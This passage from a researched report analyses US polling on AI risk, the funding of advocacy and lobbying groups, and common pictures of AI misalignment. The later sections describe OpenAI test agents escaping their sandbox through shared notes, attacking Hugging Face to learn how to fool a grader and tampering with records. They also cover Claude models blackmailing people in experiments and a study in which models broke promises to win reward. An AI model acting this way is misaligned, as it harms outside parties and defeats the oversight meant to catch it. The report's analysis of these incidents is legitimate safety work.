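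The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from a fall of just under 1 point to a rise of just under 7. A rise of 10 points is therefore very unlikely, but polls of this size would miss a real rise of 5 points about a quarter of the time. Because 36 and 39 are rounded, the unrounded difference could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, and a 4-point rise would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Weighting the answers to match the population usually makes the true error larger than this simple formula gives.

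Averaging over everyone could also hide a larger effect on the people who heard the warnings. If the real increase was 3 points and all of it occurred among the 69 percent who had followed the news, the increase in that group was about 4.3 points, which is still modest for such widely followed news.

A bigger problem is that the poll asked about AI's impact now, while the warnings were about the future. Someone could come to believe that AI might kill everyone by 2036 and still think its present effects are mixed. Many people do seem to think this, although Lange writes that everyone who did not answer "positive" or "negative" was unsure or gave no answer. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which apparently reports an earlier round of the same question, says most Americans considered the impact mixed.

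When a question doesn't allow such an answer, the results are very different. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

| Poll | Negative or bad | Positive or good | Other answers or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, earlier in 2026 | 35% | 10% | 55% |
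| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 57% | 42% | 1% |

Between the last two rows, which are a month apart, the share of people hostile to AI rose by 18 points and the share with a good opinion of it rose by 31 points. Both increases almost certainly come from asking people to choose a side, so the 18-point rise is not good evidence that hostility grew.

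Polls on questions closer to the subject of the warnings would be more informative, but the available ones asked different questions before and after September. In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67 percent expected AI to have consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Politico's 63 percent, from just after the warnings, and Quinnipiac's 73 percent, from later in September, do not clearly differ from these results.

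People also wanted AI companies to be careful long before the companies themselves called for caution. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent of respondents said companies should develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. So Amodei and Altman may mostly have been telling Americans what they already believed.

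### What else could have affected the polls

Even if the increase from 36 to 39 percent was real, the warnings may not have caused it. Opinion of AI was probably already getting worse. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten Americans said AI did more harm than good in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, up from 31 percent a year earlier. That trend, which averages less than 1 point a month, could account for part of the 3-point rise. Gallup (2026) found the largest change among young adults, after two years of improving attitudes.

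Two of the likely reasons for this are fear of job losses and opposition to data centres, neither of which concerns extinction. In June 2026, 53 percent of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Many also objected to the noise and electricity bills associated with data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Lichtenberg notes that surveys found a clear turn against data centres in February and March. Someone who became angry about a local building site in early September could have moved from "mixed" to "negative" without hearing of Coxon.

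Some warnings also came before the August poll. The employees' statement had appeared in July, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Some people may therefore have changed their minds before the poll, in which case comparing August with September would understate the influence of the companies' announcements over the whole summer.

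Politicians reacted at the same time, but they disagreed. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause in AI development, and the Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Trump dismissed the concerns as exaggerated. The warnings could have made some people more worried while Trump made others less so, leaving the average almost unchanged. This would fit the growing gap between liberals and conservatives, although that gap began earlier.

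Comparing the 69 percent who said they followed the news with everyone else wouldn't show whether the news made people more worried, since those who followed it may have been more worried to begin with. Some may also have said they followed the story because that seemed like what an informed person would do.

The large audience for Coxon's post is not good evidence of persuasion either. Huamani writes that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but Axios and Lichtenberg report that figure as views, and one person can account for several views. Many of the viewers presumably lived outside the United States. Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 150 million views. Its reporter felt that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", which may be right, but none of these polls asked about it.

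Lichtenberg suggests that the post spread partly through what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. This can happen whether a claim is true or false, so the post's popularity doesn't show whether Coxon was right. A cascade can also make agreement look more common than it is, since unconvinced people often say nothing.

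### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies talk about doom because it is good for business. A company that says its product could end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which might attract customers and investors. Huamani attributes this view to unnamed sceptics and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

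Parts of Amodei's essays could serve as both a warning and an advertisement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that political institutions move too slowly for AI. To show how fast AI is moving, he says that in four years models have gone from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That claim may worry a legislator and also persuade a customer to buy.

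Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. If a law required every developer of advanced AI to pay for a team of outside evaluators, a large company could easily afford it, but the expense might keep a small competitor out of the market. Limits on the speed of development could also protect whichever companies were ahead when the limits took effect. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage may be necessary to get competing companies to agree, but a critic would also expect a leading company to ask for it.

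Quartz made a milder version of the charge in January, calling Amodei's essay "a positioning statement" as well as an assessment of threats. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that Anthropic is accused of hype and regulatory capture because of its warnings.

Critics also complain that the companies don't act as if they believe their own warnings. The Next Web reports that Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, in February 2026, a month after Amodei's long essay about the dangers. The usual defence is that a company that stopped on its own would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The Next Web describes this as a trap, in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone. People inside the companies may sincerely believe this, though the belief also suits anyone who wants to keep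 developing AI.

Coxon wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and there is good reason to think he was sincere. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but accusing both companies of recklessness was unlikely to promote either one. We can't infer much from this about whether Amodei and Altman are sincere, because they still run companies with a great deal at stake.

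In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the commentator saanyaojha rejects the idea that Amodei's January essay was meant to protect Anthropic's market position, because Amodei seems willing to take opposing arguments seriously. That is an impression of Amodei's character, and a skilled marketer might write the same way. Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators is more useful evidence, because the company could be harmed if they found something embarrassing, though how much depends on whether they are free to publish what they find.

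The companies' disagreement is also some evidence against the simplest version of the charge. If predicting disaster were an easy way to sell AI, Zuckerberg would probably do it too. But companies can have different commercial interests, and Meta might lose more from a slowdown than Anthropic would.

People's motives for warning about AI don't determine whether they are right. A warning can be correct even if the company issuing it profits, and a researcher who gives up a fortune can be sincere but mistaken. A better way to judge whether the danger is real is to look at evidence from experiments and incidents, preferably evidence that someone outside the company has checked.

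### Distrusting the companies but believing the warnings

According to Landymore, only 26 percent of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt. In the same poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two figures add up to less than 100 percent, so there might be no one who held both views.

But the other 74 percent don't necessarily trust the companies. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, only 27 percent of Americans said they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. If the same proportions held in a single population, at least 36 percent of Americans would both lack that trust and see AI as a moderate or greater risk to humanity. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

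It makes sense to distrust AI companies and still believe their warnings about AI. People usually discount claims that make the speaker look good, such as Amodei's prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A statement that the speaker's own product might kill everyone seems to go against the speaker's interest, so it is easier to believe. Someone who thinks executives care mainly about money may also find it easy to believe that they would release something dangerous, which is another reason to take the warning seriously.

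People can also trust executives in one respect but not another. They might think Altman is honest about the danger but unfit to manage it, or that a warning is exaggerated for commercial reasons but partly true. Asking people whether the warnings are a stunt can't separate these views, since someone who answers yes could still think AI is dangerous. The messenger may also matter more to some groups, as the split between liberals and conservatives in Engagious' message test suggests.

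### Do people share the companies' expectations?

When Anthropic's leaders warn about AI, they assume it will soon become far more capable, which most Americans don't seem to expect. In *The AI expectations gap*, published on 16 October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91 percent of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

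The staff may know more about where the technology is heading, but people who doubt that AI will advance quickly are also less likely to apply to work at Anthropic. Both surveys took place in August, so they can't show whether the September warnings narrowed the gap.

The results suggest that many people fear AI without accepting the companies' forecasts. If 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity and only 39 percent expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, at least 24 percent see the risk but don't expect the discovery by then. Some of them may expect the danger to come much later. Others may imagine a disaster that doesn't require such advanced AI, such as a crude system controlling nuclear weapons or a terrorist using a more capable one.

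## What do campaign groups and industry lobbies add?

Groups that warn of human extinction from AI get much of their money from a few very rich donors, and critics accuse them of manufacturing public alarm. But 46 percent of Americans were already concerned about extinction in April 2023, before these groups spent much on reaching the public. In tests, campaign messages make people more worried, but there is little evidence on how long the worry lasts.

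### Who campaigns and who pays

The Future of Life Institute is the largest of these groups. Its audited *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. It helped organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which demands a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

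Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. The institute says on its *Finances* web page that part of this gift serves as an endowment, that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it takes no money from AI companies. In 2025, 99 percent of its revenue came from one donor. This must be the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The foundation may be holding money from Buterin's gift, but the accounts don't make this clear.

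The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, then turned to warning the public. It wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) expected to spend $7.1 million that year and about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach. It has since received $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The appeal itself raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus a matching grant.

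ControlAI, based in Britain, also wants an international ban. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimate that $50 million a year would give them "a concrete chance" of achieving one within a few years. ControlAI's *About Us* lists its methods, from drafting bills to making viral videos, but not its funders.

PauseAI, a protest movement, is much smaller. It counts more than 1,000 members and at least 15 protests in seven countries, and its British branch runs on about £100,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to the American branch, so these groups are not entirely separate.

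On the other side, the technology industry's main political network is Leading the Future. It wants a single, light set of national rules that would override stricter state laws. Most of its money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that $80.8 million was raised for the 2026 elections. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. By April, the network had announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

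AI companies are divided, however. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to a rival group of super PACs. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Public First Action wants states to keep their power to regulate AI and developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow the nonprofit to spend the company's money on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

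A former aide to President Trump launched another group, the Innovation Council, in March 2026. It planned to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Its donors are unknown. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the group called concerns about AI's safety, energy use and effect on jobs "hoaxes" on web pages it later took offline.

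Other critics want more attention for the harm AI already does. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for the two opposing camps had polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Hickok's complaint is mainly about policymakers, so Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which tested ordinary readers, don't settle it.

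### How the campaigns reach people

An open letter costs little and can get a lot of news coverage if the right people sign it. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and YouGov then polled Americans about it. In October 2025 the institute published another letter, which asked AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence. The signers included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, so almost any reader could find someone on the list to trust.

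Campaigners also commission polls to show that the public agrees with them. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute released one alongside the October letter. For the declaration of March 2026, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters, who chose between pairs of opposing statements. According to its *New Poll* (2026), more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and rejected "fast-and-loose development". Few people would choose fast-and-loose development of any technology, so majorities like this depend heavily on how the sponsor words the view it opposes.

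The Future of Life Institute's advertising is mostly about dangers other than extinction. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced a campaign of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The advertisements include praise for the hands that "built America" and the claim that a machine can't take pride in a day's work. The announcement quotes a mother who sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and doesn't mention extinction.

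Sponsored videos can reach far more people than a campaign group can alone. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley trained established creators, including one who used to make videos about romance novels, and required 60 percent of their output in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

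Industry groups pay creators too. In April 2026, a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about AI and China, according to *The Influence Machine*. The money came from Build American AI, and the agency wanted creators with left-leaning, female audiences. A WIRED report republished by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) includes a sample script in which the speaker worries that China could take personal data "from me and my kids". Viewers could not have known who paid for this opinion unless the creator told them.

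MIRI's main effort was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. MIRI says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Unlike most of the advertising, the book tries to explain why AI might go wrong. One of its main ideas, that AI is "grown, not crafted", contradicts the picture of AI as a database or a script.

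The super PACs were trying to elect candidates more than to change what people think of AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in 2026. More than $20 million of this went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI, and Public First backed him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

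### Which messages change people's minds?

Some of the earliest tests found large effects. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants, who answered questions before and after seeing a news article or video about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Participants also listed the three most likely causes of extinction. On average, 40 percent of them added AI to their list or moved it higher, with a range of 26 to 64 percent across surveys. Videos had more effect than articles.

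If the true figure is 40 percent, a survey of 50 people could find anything from about 26 to 54 percent by chance alone, so most of the differences between surveys may be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone will almost certainly think of AI when asked to name three ways humanity could end.

Wilson tested a three-minute article based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In it, a child inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some are pretending to be loyal until they have control. All of them behave well in the interview. Engineers may face the same difficulty, because a model's good behaviour in training doesn't show why it behaves well. After reading the article, 52 percent of participants were moderately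 or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more in favour of federal regulation.

This was only a pilot study, but its message explained misalignment, which many warnings about extinction leave out. The study measured concern and support for regulation, not whether readers understood the explanation, so some may have remembered only that an expert was worried.

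Experiments that compared people who saw different messages found smaller effects. Support for a pause was 4 points higher when YouGov's question included the 2023 letter's warning, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe also had a small effect. The effects may have been smaller partly because these messages were shorter than a video or an article.

Frightening people may not be the best way to win their support for regulation. A master's student at the University of Oxford tested messages with different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message did most to make people see AI as risky, but convincing them that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for winning their support. This may help explain why, in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing AI as autonomous made people feel more threatened but didn't change the policies they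 wanted.

Some campaigners now recommend talking less about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think that talking about concrete harms is more likely to move people to act. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety. The foundation's research found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements take a similar approach. Such a campaign could win support for regulation without teaching people how an AI system might come to pursue the wrong goal.

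The Observatory did not measure how long the effects it found lasted. It cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, which would leave about 3 of the original 7 percentage points. But that research was not about these messages, and people who saw them in 2023 have since heard much more about AI.

### Did a small community manufacture the alarm?

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* blames three rich donors for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. They are Moskovitz, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. The article connects them with the overlapping movements of rationality, which tries to improve how people reason, and effective altruism, which tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. It complains that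 journalists quote warnings from these circles without mentioning who pays for them. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has gone further and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

The critics are largely right about the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to get influential institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. There is less support for suspicions of foreign influence. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups involved in AI advocacy, but the request isn't evidence that anyone broke the law.

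It is harder to establish whether the money caused the public's alarm. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's total spending with two measures of American opinion. The 2023 figure comes from the institute's accounts for that year, and the 2024 figure from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

| Year | Institute's spending | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction |
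|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $16.3 million | 46% (April) | 12% (April) |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | 36% (late in the year) | 15% (April) |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | No comparable figure | 24% (December) |
| 2026 | Not yet published | No comparable figure | 34% |

Concern was already high in 2023, when the institute spent only $5.4 million on its own programmes and MIRI had barely begun to address the public. Concern then fell, although the institute's spending did not. MIRI's book, the institute's media projects and its large advertising campaign all came in 2025 or later, so they can't have caused the worry that YouGov found in 2023.

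The 2023 letter could partly explain YouGov's results, because YouGov asked its questions within weeks of the letter's publication. A letter costs almost nothing, so budgets are a poor measure of influence. The later figures also fit the critics' claim better. The share of Americans who named AI without prompting more than doubled between April 2024 and 2026, as the campaigns grew. But AI also improved quickly in those years, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had broken into real computer systems. Annual figures can't separate the campaigns' effect from that of such events.

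The reasons people give for worrying are better evidence against the claim. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. Pew also asked the 57 percent who saw a high risk to society to explain why. Of these, 27 percent mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18 percent inaccurate information and 17 percent a loss of control. That last group is about one in ten of all adults, and some of them seem to have meant that governments would be too slow to regulate AI. If campaigns about runaway AI had produced the public's alarm, more people would probably have mentioned a loss of control. These answers don't rule out that advertising about jobs and children influenced people, but most of that advertising came later.

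The community may have had more influence on AI companies than on the public. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the rationality movement's main online forum. Freethink quotes him as saying that the movement's ideas had heavily influenced leaders at four or more of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has some reason to exaggerate, but Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. Some executives' warnings may therefore have begun in the same small circle as the campaigns. Even so, the warnings of September 2026 had little visible effect on the polls.

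The industry's experience also suggests that spending doesn't easily change public opinion on AI. Leading the Future raised more for the 2026 elections than the Future of Life Institute spent in all of 2025, but it put most of its general-election money into safe seats. By Sledge's count, only about 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers took this as a sign that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

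Campaigners reply that they are warning people about a real danger that most still know too little about. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, describes a "massive awareness gap". Campaigners also point to allies as varied as labour unions and a conservative think tank, though not all of these share the fear of extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but worries that many are "too cozy" with those companies.

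Campaigners disagree about how much they have achieved. MIRI told potential donors that mainstream coverage of the industry now routinely mentions rogue superintelligence. Wilson, arguing for more public outreach, wrote that existential risk had mostly dropped out of major media conversations. The 27-country study of news coverage, which ended in October 2024, is closer to Wilson's view, since few of the articles it examined mentioned existential risk.

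## Which pictures of misalignment are the most distorted?

The most distorted of six common pictures of AI danger is the machine that turns on people once it becomes conscious, followed by the program that can only do what it was told. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to and the attack didn't require consciousness. The beliefs that doom is certain and that the danger is pure hype contain more truth than either of these pictures, and are wrong mainly because they rule out too many possibilities.

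### A test for distortion

A picture can be wrong about one thing and right about another, so it helps to ask five separate questions about each:

1. Does it get the cause right, meaning why an AI would do something its developers and users did not intend?
2. Does it fit the evidence from experiments and incidents?
3. Does it get the conditions right, such as how much freedom the AI has and who is watching it?
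4. Does it give a reasonable idea of how likely the harm is?
5. Does it point to a remedy that would help?

An answer counts as wrong only if it conflicts with good evidence. If AI researchers disagree among themselves, the answer counts as disputed, since taking one side of an expert dispute isn't distortion. The same standard applies to pictures that understate the danger, so a claim that catastrophe is impossible needs as much evidence as a claim that it is inevitable.

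Most of these pictures have milder versions. For example, "AI usually does what people tell it" is true of most conversations with a chatbot. The test applies to the strong versions, which use words like "only", "always" and "certain".

### How models learn the wrong thing

The flattering version of ChatGPT was trained with a reward that differed slightly from what OpenAI wanted. A model might also learn the more general goal of getting high scores from its grader (the automated process that evaluates its answers). This is hard to detect because a model that aims at good behaviour and one that aims at high scores will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

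*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. One copy was trained on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

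| Version of the model | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, so the figures don't show how often a finished product would break a promise. The early version is also hard to judge, because both sets of documents mentioned honesty so often that they made it more honest. But Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the grader and the users merely preferred different styles of code.

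Anthropic has investigated a different failure, the blackmail in its 2025 experiment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training was chat, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with email and other tools. With little to guide it, the model seems to have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

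Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in tests very similar to the one used to measure its misbehaviour, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked at least as well with a fraction of the data, and it also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. Training directly on situations like the test did not produce this broader improvement, so a model can pass a test without having become much safer.

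The advice conversations may be an exception. Lindsey, writing in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, said that alignment training often generalises poorly and may change a model's behaviour only in narrow situations (*Interpretability team priorities update*).

### OpenAI's escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Many copies of a model worked as agents, each on its own task, and were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents left notes for each other in a shared storage system, found a way from there to the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

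OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the groups identified about 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they reasoned in writing that the grader might reject it. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the grader worked so that the agents could trick it. OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, though it also says that reasoning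 about the grader led many of them to continue. The effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

OpenAI ran the test under unusual conditions. It had not applied many of the safeguards used in its public products, and it had allowed the most involved agents an enormous amount of reasoning. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, attempts to break into other systems could be more than 100 times rarer. Even in the original test, one agent declined to join in, calling the others' activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a fellow agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

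Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four milder cases, in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million could understate the chance of such an incident, since in many of the transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar, and an earlier search had missed one of the four cases.

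### Where AI researchers disagree

Researchers don't agree on how likely a catastrophe is. In the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 16.2 percent on average. The average doesn't show how widely their answers varied, but no more than 18 percent of them can have thought a catastrophe at least 90 percent likely. If 18 percent had answered "90 percent", the average would have reached 16.2 even with everyone else answering "zero". The true share was almost certainly smaller, because some of the others must have seen at least a little risk. The survey is three years old, and the events of 2026 may have changed some minds.

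People who think well of today's models can still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about the future. Less than a year later, he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Experts also read the Hugging Face incident differently. OpenAI lists specific causes and fixes, such as better monitoring and training agents to stop when a task is impossible. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company is wrong to believe the problem is "mostly prosaic". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

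They all accept that the attack happened and that nobody ordered it, but they disagree about what it implies for more capable systems. That disagreement is real, so neither a 1 percent nor a 40 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe counts as a distortion here.

### The hostile robot and the conscious machine

The picture of a robot that hates us is wrong about why AI causes harm. In the written reasoning that OpenAI published, agents celebrate ("Bingo"), plan and occasionally object, but none expresses hostility towards people. The agents harmed Hugging Face because its systems looked useful for passing a test. OpenAI chose which extracts to publish, but METR and Redwood also read the agents' reasoning and came to a similar conclusion about their motives.

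The picture has some basis, since AI models have threatened to blackmail people in experiments. Stories about hostile machines may have influenced the models as well as the public. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude probably learned from science fiction how an AI in such a situation behaves. When they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. But an AI can imitate a resentful character without resenting anyone. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was playing a character.

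Someone who expects hatred will also look for the wrong warning signs. The flattering chatbot was friendly, and the July agents politely asked one another for consent before emailing a stranger. Fear of a hostile AI does suggest one useful remedy, keeping it away from systems it could damage, which also helps if the AI is just chasing a score. But making the July agents fonder of people would have helped less than rewarding them for admitting they were stuck, which is one of the changes OpenAI is now making.

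In the picture of the conscious machine, AI has subjective experience. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults on this subject for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, which could include seeing things or feeling pain.

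| | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that some AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance that some AI will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance that some AI will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Agree that AI with subjective experience is more dangerous to humanity | 46% | 59% |
| Disagree that it is more dangerous | 25% | 14% |

Expecting conscious AI this century is not a distortion, since the public's forecasts are close to the researchers'. Publishing AI research doesn't make someone an authority on consciousness, but experts have no settled view that the public could have missed. Researchers also disagree about whether consciousness would make AI more dangerous, though more think it would than think it wouldn't.

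The distortion is the idea that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. Dreksler and colleagues did not ask about this directly, but they asked whether AI without subjective experience could do various things as well as a person. Most of the public thought it would need such experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the listed abilities. Someone who believes that only a conscious machine could write a complex book may well believe the same about planning a break-in.

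The July agents planned an attack, divided up the work and tampered with records of what they had done. Some of the researchers might now give a figure higher than 1 percent for today's systems. But training had rewarded agents for getting past graders, and that explains the attack whether or not the agents felt anything.

This picture can also lead people to be alarmed by a chatbot that talks about its feelings and to ignore an agent that never mentions them. It leads to the wrong remedy too. In the survey, 41 percent of the public and 17 percent of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. There may be good moral reasons to ban conscious AI, but a ban would not have protected Hugging Face.

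### The obedient program and the off switch

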